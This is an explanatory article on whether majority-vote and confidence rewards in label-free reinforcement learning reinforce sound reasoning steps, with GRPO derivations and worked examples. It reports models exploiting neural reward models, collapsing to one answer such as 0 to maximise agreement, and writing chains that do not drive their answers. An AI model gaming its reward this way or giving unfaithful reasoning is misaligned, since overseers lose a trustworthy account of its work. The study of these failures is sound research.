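# Whether final-answer agreement rewards sound intermediate reasoning steps

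## What do agreement and confidence rewards measure, and what makes a reasoning step sound?

When a language model solves a problem in writing, its response usually consists of a chain of thought, or chain, followed by a final answer. The chain is the text in which the model works towards a result. The final answer is often a single number or expression that a program can extract and compare. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car park with 3 cars where 2 more arrive. The chain states that there were 3 cars, that 2 arrived and that 3 + 2 = 5, and the final answer is 5.

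Developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's step-by-step reasoning. The model writes many responses to the same question, a rule gives each response a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Each sampled response, including its reasoning chain and final answer, is called a rollout. The reward often comes from an answer key. Label-free training uses neither an answer key nor human judgment, and computes the reward from the model's own output. The reward is commonly based on either agreement among the rollouts on a final answer or the model's confidence in the words it wrote. Nobody checks the reasoning steps in either case, so any improvement in them is a side effect.

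### From one answer to a score on every token

The baseline for comparison is training with an answer key. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way. DeepSeek used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. For mathematics, a program compares the answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. This is the answer-key reward, also called a verifiable reward. R1-Zero had a second reward for keeping to the format, but DeepSeek put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. It also left out neural reward models because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. On AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

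The algorithm behind this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO grades on a curve. For each question the model samples a group of rollouts (16 for R1-Zero), and each rollout i gets an "advantage", its reward r_i relative to the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

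Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. GRPO assigns that number to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it. Other terms in the objective limit how far one update can move the model and how far it can drift from a reference model. If all 16 rollouts have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. Because the advantage depends on how a rollout compares with the others in its group, practitioners often run GRPO with many samples per question, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

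Every step in a rollout gets the same value, whether or not that step is correct. A mistaken line gets +1.73 if the rollout ends in the right answer, and a correct line gets −0.58 if the rollout fails.

Developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step of a reasoning chain, not only its final answer. In the version of GRPO that *DeepSeekMath* pairs with a PRM, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones.

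### Replacing the key with a vote

Majority voting began as a way to choose a model's answer without further training. In a method they called self-consistency, Wang and colleagues sampled 40 responses to each question, discarded the reasoning chains and kept the most common final answer. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even by different routes, while faulty chains reach different answers. The experiments support half of this hypothesis by showing that the most common answer is right more often than the answer from a single response, but they did not measure whether the chains behind it were sound.

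Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a training signal. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, since the model trains on the very questions it will face in the test, without their answers. The procedure is short:

1. The model samples 64 responses to a question.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the voted answer, or pseudo-label, and takes the place of the key.
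4. Each rollout gets a majority-vote reward: 1 if its final answer equals the voted answer, otherwise 0.
5. GRPO updates the model on 32 of the 64 rollouts.

Each new vote uses the updated model, so the pseudo-labels change during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 with this method.

Rewarding agreement with the majority answer works even on problems the model mostly gets wrong. Suppose eight rollouts give the answers 7, 7, 7, 4, 4, 9, 2 and 5, and the correct answer is 4. The majority answer is 7, so the three rollouts that answered 7 are wrongly rewarded and the two that answered 4 wrongly get zero. But the rollouts that answered 9, 2 and 5 also get zero, as they would if graded against the correct answer. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". Early in training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of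 questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct because the wrong answers were widely scattered.

That 92% counts every rollout equally, but GRPO does not. If a sixth of a group shares the voted answer, each of those rollouts has an advantage of about +2.24 and each of the others about −0.45. When the vote is wrong, the few rollouts rewarded by mistake therefore have the most weight in the update. A "correct" reward here means only that the final answer received the same reward an answer key would have given it.

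### Confidence as a reward

A confidence reward is computed without a vote, from the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token at each position in a response. The model is confident at a position when nearly all the probability is on one token, and unsure when it is spread over many. The reward condenses these probabilities into one number per rollout, and the published versions differ mainly in how they do this. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "certainty-based" rewards like these from "ensemble-based" ones, which include the majority vote. Using either kind assumes that what it measures, confidence or agreement, correlates with correctness.

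Most confidence rewards cover the whole response, so unlike the vote, they depend on the text of the chain. They measure how predictable that text was to the model that wrote it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that low surprisal shows a response is probable under the model, not that it is correct. A model that consistently makes the same error will write the faulty step with high confidence.

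He et al. argue that agreement and confidence rewards have much the same effect, which they call sharpening. Training makes the responses a model was already likely to give even more likely. This helps when those responses were correct and does harm when they were not.

### Four properties of a chain

Dividing the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 gives 1/4. Striking out the 6 in each number also gives 1/4, but that method is invalid. Striking out the 2s in 12/24 gives 1/4 again, when the right answer is 1/2. Apart from trivial cases, striking out a shared digit gives the right answer for only four two-digit fractions below one (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). A model trained only on those four would receive the full answer-key reward for cancelling digits.

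At least four different things can be good or bad about such a response. The simplest is whether the final answer is correct.

A step is sound if it is true and follows from the question and the earlier steps, and a chain is sound if every step is sound and none is missing. In the cancelling chain, the equation 16/64 = 1/4 is true, but the step is unsound because the equation does not follow from striking out digits.

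Answer support is whether the chain as written justifies the answer given. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "reasoning faithfulness" and uses a language model to grade each response as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. Support is weaker than soundness. The cancelling rule is invalid, but a reader who accepts it will agree that it leads to 1/4.

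Causal faithfulness is whether the model's answer depends on the written steps at all, which researchers test by changing or removing them. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, point out that a chain can be causally faithful or readable without being both. A model may write a detailed chain that anyone could check but that had no influence on its answer. Or its answer may depend heavily on a chain too vague for any reader to reconstruct the solution.

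Four imaginary responses to 16/64 keep the properties apart:

| What happens | Answer correct | Steps sound | Answer supported | Answer depends on chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model divides by 16 and answers 1/4; without the division it would answer something else | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| It writes the same text, but would answer 1/4 with no chain at all | yes | yes | yes | no |
| It cancels the sixes and answers 1/4; without the cancelling it would answer something else | yes | no | yes, granting the rule | yes |
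| It divides by 16, finds 1/4, then answers 0 as it does to every question | no | yes | no | no |

The first two responses have identical text, so telling them apart takes an experiment on the model. Label-free training can push a model toward the behaviour in the last row, even though that example looks contrived. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with the majority-vote reward, performance rose and then collapsed after about 500 steps, as the model converged on a single output that maximised agreement. Once every rollout ends in the answer 0, every rollout earns a reward of 1 and every advantage is zero, so the reward can no longer move the model away from that answer.

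Ordinary model solutions can also reach a correct answer despite wrong steps, or a wrong answer despite many right ones. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge every step of 1,000 random solutions by Qwen3-8B to mathematics problems. Half of the 388 solutions with a correct answer (194) contained at least one wrong step, while 18 of the 609 with a wrong answer contained none. In total, 18.2% of the steps in correct-answer solutions were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in wrong-answer solutions were right. GRPO with an answer key would have reinforced those wrong steps and penalised those right ones.

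Those counts depend on the judge's accuracy. Code allows a more reliable check, because running the program gives the true value at each point. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) includes such a test for CodeReasoner-7B, a model trained with rewards on the final answer only. The model got 85.6% of final answers right but only 63.5% of the intermediate values.

### What a reward on the answer can do for the steps

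None of this means that an answer-based reward is useless for reasoning. Two rollouts with the same final answer get the same reward whatever their chains contain, so the reward can favour sound steps only through a statistical link. Among the rollouts for a given question, sound chains have to end in the rewarded answer more often than unsound ones do:

P(rewarded answer | sound chain) > P(rewarded answer | unsound chain)

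When the reward comes from matching an answer key, there is good reason to expect it to favor sound steps. In the sample of Xie and colleagues, 92% of the solutions without a wrong step (194 of 212) had the correct answer, compared with 25% of the 785 solutions with a wrong step. The link that GRPO can use is probably weaker than this gap suggests, because GRPO only compares rollouts for the same problem. The sample mixes easy problems, where both steps and answers tend to be right, with hard ones, where neither tends to be.

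Rewarding agreement with a majority vote makes the link between sound reasoning and reward less certain, because the majority answer may be wrong. When it is, a sound chain that reaches the right answer gets no reward. Confidence rewards favor sound reasoning only if the model tends to be more certain while writing sound chains than unsound ones.

This would matter less if someone could always check the chains afterwards, but the case for label-free training is strongest where nobody can. He and colleagues motivate it by the prospect of models that match or exceed human experts, for which reliable answer keys are harder to obtain. Yang and colleagues add that human checking gets more expensive as chains grow longer, and that on tasks near the limit of expertise the checkers may need a model's help to find the errors. In mathematics, an answer key eventually exposes the digit-cancelling rule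 on a problem like 12/24, where the rule gives the wrong answer. Without a key, a model that cancels digits consistently would produce matching answers on 12/24 as readily as on 16/64, and the vote would reward both. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges in its review of the field that it remains unsettled when label-free training works, even judged by final answers alone.

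## When does rewarding the majority answer favour sound chains, and when does it favour unsound ones?

A majority-vote reward gives the same score to every rollout that ends in the voted answer, so its effect on soundness depends on which chains reach that answer. Suppose a model samples 16 rollouts for a question and 10 of them give the voted answer, 7 by sound chains and 3 by unsound ones. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so GRPO gives each of the 10, sound or unsound, an advantage of about +0.77 and each of the other 6 about −1.29.

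The update can still favour sound chains as a group. Suppose five of the six losing rollouts are unsound, and the sixth has a sound chain but the wrong number in the answer box. The average advantage is then +0.52 for the eight sound chains and −0.52 for the eight unsound ones, because seven of the sound chains reached the voted answer and only three of the unsound ones did.

### The condition for a single update

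Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turned this reasoning into a theorem about training with an answer key. It uses three quantities for each question:

- p is the share of the model's chains that are sound.
- α is the probability that a sound chain reaches the correct answer.
- β is the probability that an unsound chain reaches the correct answer.

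The mean reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β. A sound chain earns α on average, which differs from the mean by α − μ = (1 − p)(α − β). Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the expected advantages:

sound chain: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound chain: −p(α − β)/σ

With p = 1/2, α = 7/8 and β = 3/8, these formulas give the +0.52 and −0.52 above. The theorem assumes that the group is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to stabilise, that the rewards are not all the same, and that α > β. Under those assumptions, sound chains have a positive expected advantage and unsound chains have a negative one.

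The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that α is greater than β, because the difference between them determines the sign of both formulas. Wen and colleagues justify the assumption by arguing that pretraining on huge amounts of text gives models a strong tendency to reason logically. They accept that it can fail if a model has picked up a bias that leads to the right answer for a bad reason, in which case training would reinforce the unsound chains.

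Their proof covers only answer keys, and the extension to votes below is not in their paper. The algebra does not require the rewarded answer to be correct, so it also holds when the rewarded answer is the voted one. Let α_v be the probability that a sound chain reaches the voted answer, and β_v the probability that an unsound chain does. If the group is large enough that no single rollout decides the vote, sound chains have a positive expected advantage exactly when α_v is greater than β_v.

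For questions with a single right answer, whether rewarding the majority answer favours sound or unsound chains depends mostly on whether that answer is correct. When it is correct, α_v and β_v equal α and β, and rewarding agreement with the vote has the same effect as rewarding agreement with the answer key. When it is wrong, a chain made only of true steps that follow from the question can reach it only through a slip in copying out the result, so α_v is close to zero. But β_v must be above zero, because some chains produced the winning answer. The sign therefore reverses, and the update favours unsound chains.

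The penalty grows as more of the wrong chains agree on the same answer. If a share v of the rollouts gives the wrong voted answer, every other rollout has an advantage of −√(v/(1 − v)), which is −0.5 when v is 20% and −3 when v is 90%. *CoRE* (2026) points out that chains ending in some other wrong answer are also penalised, so sound chains are disadvantaged only relative to chains that give the voted answer.

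### Where many updates lead

He and colleagues worked out the end point of repeated voting on one question. They start from a standard training objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. Call the strength of the penalty τ. For a fixed voted answer, the best possible update has a simple form: it multiplies the probability of every chain that ends in the voted answer by e^(1/τ), leaves the others alone, and rescales everything to add up to 1. If the voted answer had a share v before the update, its new share is

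v·e^(1/τ) / (v·e^(1/τ) + 1 − v)

With τ = 1, a share of 60% becomes 80%, then 92%, then 97%. A real gradient step covers only part of that distance.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The voted answer must stay the same as in the first round, and each step must make at least some minimum amount of progress. The voted answer's share then approaches 100%, and the gap shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. The probability of each chain in the limit is

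initial probability of the chain / initial probability of the voted answer

for chains that end in the initial voted answer, and zero for all others. All the probability moves to the chains that reach the initial voted answer, in their original proportions.

Combining this limit with the quantities in the theorem of Wen and colleagues gives a formula for soundness at the end of training. It equals the share of sound chains among those that gave the voted answer at the start:

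final soundness = p·α_v / (p·α_v + (1 − p)·β_v)

In the limit, soundness rises above its initial value p exactly when α_v is greater than β_v. This is the same condition under which one update favours sound chains.

### Two questions followed to the end

Take 100 chains on a question where the vote is right. Forty sound and 20 unsound chains reach the correct answer, and the other 40, all unsound, scatter over many wrong answers. As training moves probability to the voted answer, the mix changes like this:

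| Rollouts with the voted answer | Sound chains, as a share of all chains | Unsound chains that reach the voted answer, as a share of unsound chains |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 33% |
| 80% | 53% | 57% |
| 95% | 63% | 86% |
| 100% | 67% | 100% |

Soundness rises from 40% to 67% and stops there. Rewarding matches with an answer key would give the same result, because the majority answer agrees with the key. The last column, β_v, shows why the improvement ends. Training removes the unsound chains that miss the answer, and once all the remaining unsound chains reach it too, the reward no longer distinguishes them from sound ones.

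Wen and colleagues expect the opposite. In discussing the theorem, they argue that β falls during training as spurious correlations weaken, which widens the gap between α and β. But rewarding the answer to a single question does not itself push β down. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) reports a training run that fits the pessimistic account better. GRPO with a reward for the answer and the format raised the share of correct answers on a hard set of logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the chains still frequently contained invalid steps. If half of the trained model's chains were unsound, more than 80% of those must have ended in the right answer.

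On a second question, the majority answer is wrong. Of 100 chains, 30 sound and 10 unsound ones reach the correct answer, 45 unsound ones share one wrong answer, and the other 15 are scattered across other answers, so the wrong answer wins by 45 to 40. In the limit, rewarding the majority answer gives those 45 chains all the probability, and soundness falls from 30% to zero. Agreement rises from 45% to 100%, so a developer who monitored only the reward would see steady improvement. Rewarding agreement with an answer key would instead raise soundness to 75%, since 30 of the 40 chains with the correct answer are sound.

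The mix of reward errors changes as the wrong answer spreads. At the start, the vote wrongly rewards 45 chains and wrongly denies a reward to 40. Once the wrong answer reaches 80% of chains, only about 15 in 100 still give the correct one, so most errors are rewards for wrong responses. *TRUER* (2026) reports a similar pattern from an audit of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during vote training on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Wrongly rewarded responses made up 82% of the reward errors in the last stretch of training.

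Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, reward every answer, not only the majority one, based on how often it appears and how uncertain the model was while writing the responses that led to it. This could slow the loss of sound chains on the second question, but it cannot raise the 67% limit on the first, because chains with the same answer still get the same reward.

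### How easily unsound chains reach the rewarded answer

Both α and β depend on the kind of question, especially on how many answers are possible. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a language model compared solutions to competition mathematics problems with reference solutions, and very rarely found a correct answer with invalid reasoning or a wrong answer with valid reasoning. The paper attributes this to the large number of possible values, which gives a bad argument little chance of reaching the right one. By contrast, models that had to choose the better of two responses often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique. The mathematics result seems to conflict with that of Xie and colleagues, who found a wrong step in half of the solutions with correct answers. But the two audits used different models and problems, and a judge that grades every step can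 fail a solution whose overall argument would pass.

For multiple-choice questions, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, write β as a mixture of guessing and bias:

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model leans towards the right option despite flawed reasoning. Going from 4 options to 10 cuts the chance of guessing correctly at random from 25% to 10%. But s can stay high if the wrong options are so weak that a model can eliminate them without solving the problem.

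Guo and colleagues found that the quality of the wrong options mattered more than their number. They cut exam questions down to two options and trained Qwen2-7B with an answer key. Its accuracy afterwards was 39.87% when the wrong option was the weakest available and 46.98% when it was the strongest. They measured accuracy but not soundness, so they explained the gain by a lower β without observing it.

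Tempting wrong options help with an answer key because they catch flawed reasoning. With a vote they can do the reverse. Suppose 30 of 100 chains are sound and correct, and the 70 unsound ones choose among four options:

- If the unsound chains split evenly, the correct option gets 47.5 votes and wins. Final soundness is 63%, with either the key or the vote.
- If one tempting wrong option attracts 60% of the unsound chains and the rest split evenly among the other three, it gets 42 votes and the correct option 39. The key would now lead to 76% soundness, and the vote leads to zero.

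Open-ended questions give wrong answers more room to differ, but they can still coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how often this happens by switching a reasoning mode on and off in the same models. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match in all ten comparisons over five benchmarks. The result also held in all nine comparisons restricted to the problems each mode got wrong, which suggests that it did not come only from a change in which problems the models got wrong. Reasoning also shrank the set of problems on which a vote could make a difference by a factor of 2.7. A vote over reasoning chains may therefore go wrong on fewer questions, but with more agreement when it does.

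Rewarding the majority answer is most likely to favour unsound chains on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty, and hard questions are also where a model has the most to learn.

Taking more rollouts does not help when the model's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this case from the one where a small sample happens to miss the most probable answer. More rollouts reduce only the second kind of error. In the first case, they make the wrong answer more likely to win. On a question with two possible answers where the model is right 30% of the time, the paper's bound implies that the vote is wrong at least 72% of the time with 16 rollouts,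 and at least 99% of the time with 64.

### Voted answers that change

The limit theorem assumes that the answer that wins the first vote keeps winning. He et al. checked this by training on four questions separately, for 50 steps each, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The voted answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5%.

Their main experiments use 8 rollouts per question, and when two answers are close, the leading answer is much less stable in a small sample. On the question where the wrong answer leads by 45% to 40%, a sample of 64 rollouts would give the wrong answer the most votes about 64% of the time and the right one about 31%, with ties in the remaining cases. Early training would therefore push the model sometimes toward the right answer and sometimes toward the wrong one, and a few chance votes could put the right answer ahead permanently. Chance can also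 turn a narrow correct majority into a wrong one.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the votes on each question during real training runs. Voted answers often changed early on and then settled. On the MATH-500 questions where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse during training or stayed wrong throughout, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at first and almost none by the final third of training. Some decline is expected because the researchers selected questions that ended badly. But the initial 58% means the correct answer had been ahead in many of these votes and still lost, which the theorem rules out. The problem was much smaller in a stronger model. Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% of the MATH-500 questions, compared with 53.8% for the Llama model.

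### Whether the proportions stay fixed

The 67% in the first worked question also depends on the chains behind the voted answer keeping their original proportions. He and colleagues derive this from the ideal update, which multiplies the probability of each of those chains by the same factor. Their single-question test measured only the total share of the voted answer, so it does not show whether sound and unsound chains leading to that answer keep their ratio in practice.

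Two theoretical papers disagree about this. In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) model GRPO as a smooth flow of probability and find that the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded chains stays constant, as in the limit theorem. But nothing restores the ratio if it changes, and each update uses a finite sample, so the ratio drifts at random until a few chains dominate. If the first question had one sound method and one unsound shortcut, pure drift would make the sound method take over in about two-thirds of runs and the shortcut in the rest. The 67% would then be an average across runs, and no single run would end at that value.

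Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, find a systematic push instead of neutral drift. They group chains into clusters that share a solution strategy. For two clusters with the same reward, the expected change in the logarithm of their ratio at each step is

η·A·K·(π₁ − π₂)

where η is the learning rate, A the advantage that both clusters receive, K the number of rollouts, and π₁ and π₂ the clusters' current probabilities. The more common strategy gains, and it gains faster as its lead grows. The two papers reach different results because they model the update differently. The first lets the reward scale each chain's probability directly. The second adjusts the scores from which a model computes its probabilities, and there a common strategy receives a larger adjustment simply because it appears in more rollouts. Lochab and colleagues confirmed their prediction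 in a toy model with three correct outputs.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) offers some support from the training of real language models. It describes a "rank bias" in GRPO, meaning that GRPO reinforces correct solutions that are already probable more than rare ones. Adding a bonus for unlikely solutions reversed this bias, and making more passes over each batch of rollouts also helped the rare ones.

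A push towards common strategies can favour unsound reasoning even when most chains are sound. Suppose the 40 sound chains on the first question use eight different methods, five chains each, while the 20 unsound chains all use the same shortcut. The shortcut is then the most common strategy, and the formula predicts that it gains on every sound method. Final soundness could end up well below 67%, with every answer still correct. Rare methods also risk disappearing. A method with a probability of 1% appears in only about 15% of groups of 16 rollouts, and it gets no reward in the others.

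### Questions that share a model

These calculations all assume a separate model for each question. In practice, one set of parameters produces the chains for every question, so an update on one question changes the chains on others.

He and colleagues observed both the isolated effect and the shared one, using a confidence reward. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 questions separately, it became more certain of its original answer on 22 of them, whether that answer was right or wrong, and changed between right and wrong on only three. They then trained separately on each of six questions for which the highest-rewarded response was mostly wrong. This reinforced wrong answers, but the model also went from wrong to right on two questions it had not trained on, which no calculation for a single question could predict. The shared effect is dominant in ordinary training. *Wrong Votes,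 Right Gradients* estimates that a question's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output at practical batch sizes.

The limits of 67% and zero therefore need not hold for real networks. Soundness on the first question could rise above 67% if the unsound shortcut fails on other questions and training penalises it there. Soundness on the second could recover if a sound method wins the vote on similar questions and the model carries it over to this one. Both changes require training to penalise the shortcut on some other question. An answer key penalises it wherever it gives a wrong answer, as digit cancelling does on 12/24, but a vote penalises that wrong answer only if enough of the model's other chains agree on a different one.

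## Does training on votes differ from training on an answer key?

If training on votes changes a model in the same way as training on an answer key, findings about the reasoning chains of key-trained models also apply to vote-trained ones. The two methods often lead to similar accuracy. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* lists six earlier comparisons in which researchers trained the same model both ways, and training on votes produced between 55% and 100% of the accuracy gain from training on the key.

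The theorem about repeated voting on one question cannot explain gains this large, because under it a model's accuracy cannot exceed that of its first votes. Zuo and colleagues found that their models exceeded that limit and came close to the accuracy of models trained on the same test questions with the answers.

### Comparing the two updates

A training update is a long list of small changes to the model's parameters, which together form a vector. The cosine of the angle between two updates measures how similar their directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

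*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* describes a way to compare rewards on identical data. For each rollout, the researchers stored a compressed copy of its gradient, the direction that would make that rollout more likely. The GRPO update is the sum of these gradients, weighted by the rollouts' advantages, so changing the advantages gives the update that any other reward would have produced from the same rollouts. The vote and the key give different advantages only on questions where the voted answer is wrong.

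Even two updates computed with an answer key differ if they come from different questions, so a cosine of 1 is the wrong standard. The researchers split the questions into two halves and compared updates across them. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the cosine between two answer-key updates was 0.842, and between a vote update and an answer-key update it was 0.834. They then corrected for the noise that comes from having a limited number of questions:

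corrected cosine = (vote vs key) / √((key vs key) × (vote vs vote))

The vote-against-vote cosine is 0.831, so the corrected cosine is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 0.997. Across all five models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, the corrected cosine was between 0.997 and 1.013. Values above 1 are due to sampling error.

The 95% interval includes 1 for every model, but some intervals are much wider than others. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the lower end is 0.988, which corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it is 0.921, or about 23 degrees, so there could still be a real difference.

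The measurements also leave out questions whose rollouts were all right or all wrong, because an answer key gives no signal on them. A vote can still give a signal if the wrong rollouts disagree with each other. Including those questions for Qwen3-4B-Base left the corrected cosine near 1 (0.985), but the vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the answer-key update.

### Why a wrong vote barely moves its own question

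The agreement is surprising because the votes were often wrong. At the start of training, the majority answer of Qwen3-4B-Base was right on only about a third of the questions. But all questions share the same parameters, and a question's own gradient has little special influence over it. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the output on that question less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a large batch, the other questions easily outweigh it. The table shows how much of the change in a question's output came from its own gradient:

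| Model | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 9.8% | 3.4% | 0.38% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 3.4% | 0.86% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 29.7% | 25.7% | 0.83% |

In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 of the questions in the comparison had a wrong majority answer. The researchers estimated that the update from training on the votes would still make the correct answer more likely on 82% of these questions. This effect came from the other questions in the batch and was almost exactly as strong as with an answer key.

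### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* splits the vote update into two parts:

vote update = (1 − shrinkage) × answer-key update + misdirection

Shrinkage shortens the update without changing its direction, much as a lower learning rate would. Misdirection is the part of the vote update at right angles to the answer-key update. After 20 steps of vote training, shrinkage was 2% and the misdirection was 0.24 times as long as the answer-key update, so the two updates were 14 degrees apart. At step 10 the misdirection was much larger, at 0.62, but even two answer-key updates agreed poorly at that point. The paper does not explain this.

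The size of the misdirection depends on whether errors on different questions point the same way. A hundred arrows of length 1 in random directions add up to an arrow about 10 long, while a hundred pointing the same way add up to 100. If errors and answer-key gradients have the same typical size per question, the length R of the misdirection, relative to the answer-key update, is given by

R² = ε(1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_k)

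where B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong vote. The average cosine between the errors on two different questions is ρ_e, and the average cosine between their answer-key gradients is ρ_k. With ε = 30% and ρ_k = 0.02, the formula gives:

| Questions in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors are as similar as the answer-key gradients (ρ_e = 0.02) |
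|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors average out as the batch grows, however common they are, but errors that share a direction never fully cancel. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, answer-key gradients on questions where the majority answer was correct had an average cosine similarity of 0.022. The average for vote errors was below 0.0005, about the same as for a purely random reward.

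An experiment with deliberately corrupted answer keys tested whether the pattern of errors matters as well as their number. If each 0-or-1 reward r flips at random with probability q, its expected value becomes (1 − 2q)r + q. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so the constant q drops out, and the expected update is (1 − 2q) times the original. Flipping 20% of rewards at random should therefore shorten the update to 60% of its length without changing its direction. The measured cosine between the corrupted and original updates was 1.011. The researchers then flipped rewards by a rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. The cosine fell to 0.287 at the same 20% error rate and to −0.129 at 31%, where the update pointed slightly away from the answer-key direction.

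Voting should therefore go wrong where a model makes the same mistake on many questions. If a model cancels digits in every fraction, for example, its wrong votes would all reinforce the same rule, and the errors would add up as they do in the last column of the table. The paper predicts this for widely shared misconceptions, but no such case appeared in its measurements, which were all on mathematics problems.

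### The same measurement for confidence rewards

Confidence rewards agree less well with an answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* tested self-certainty, the reward that a method called Intuitor uses. Self-certainty is high when the model's probabilities for the next token are far from uniform. Because this reward can also depend on how long a response is, the researchers calculated a second version that controls for length. The corrected cosines with the answer-key update were:

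| Model | Self-certainty | Self-certainty, controlling for length |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.902 | 0.969 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.536 | 0.959 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.855 | 0.786 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.883 | 0.756 |

Self-certainty favours confident writing on every question, so its errors share a direction. Votes weighted by self-certainty have the same problem. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, choosing the answer with the highest total self-certainty instead of the most common answer gave a cosine of 0.975, with an interval that excludes 1. The lower values for the Llama models could come from the model family or from instruction tuning, since both Llama models were instruction-tuned and the Qwen models were not. Either way, evidence from answer-key training is a weaker guide to confidence rewards than to votes.

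### Where the two runs separate

The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice, once with an answer key and once with votes. Both runs used the same questions in the same order, 256 per step for 26 steps. Their accuracy on the training questions was practically identical through step 15.

By step 20, training on the answer key had produced better results than training on votes on MATH-500, which was not part of the training data. The most common of 64 sampled answers was right on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after vote training and 84.5% after answer-key training. The accuracy of single responses differed much less, rising by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with the key. Vote training thus gave 90% of the key's gain on single responses but only about a quarter of its gain on majority answers. It mostly taught the model to give on the first try an answer that its majority would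 already have chosen.

Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a correct one after 20 steps of vote training. Resampling alone would produce changes at about a third of that rate. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from updates on other questions.

Errors can cancel within each batch and still build up over a run. The gap between the two models is approximately the sum of the errors made at every step. If errors at different steps have an average cosine c, their sum after T steps is √(T(1 + (T − 1)c)) times as long as one error. The researchers measured c = 0.030 over nine steps, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for answer-key gradients. After nine steps, the formula gives 3.3, barely more than the 3 expected from unrelated errors. After 1,000 steps, it gives 176, compared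 with 32 for unrelated errors, assuming c stays the same.

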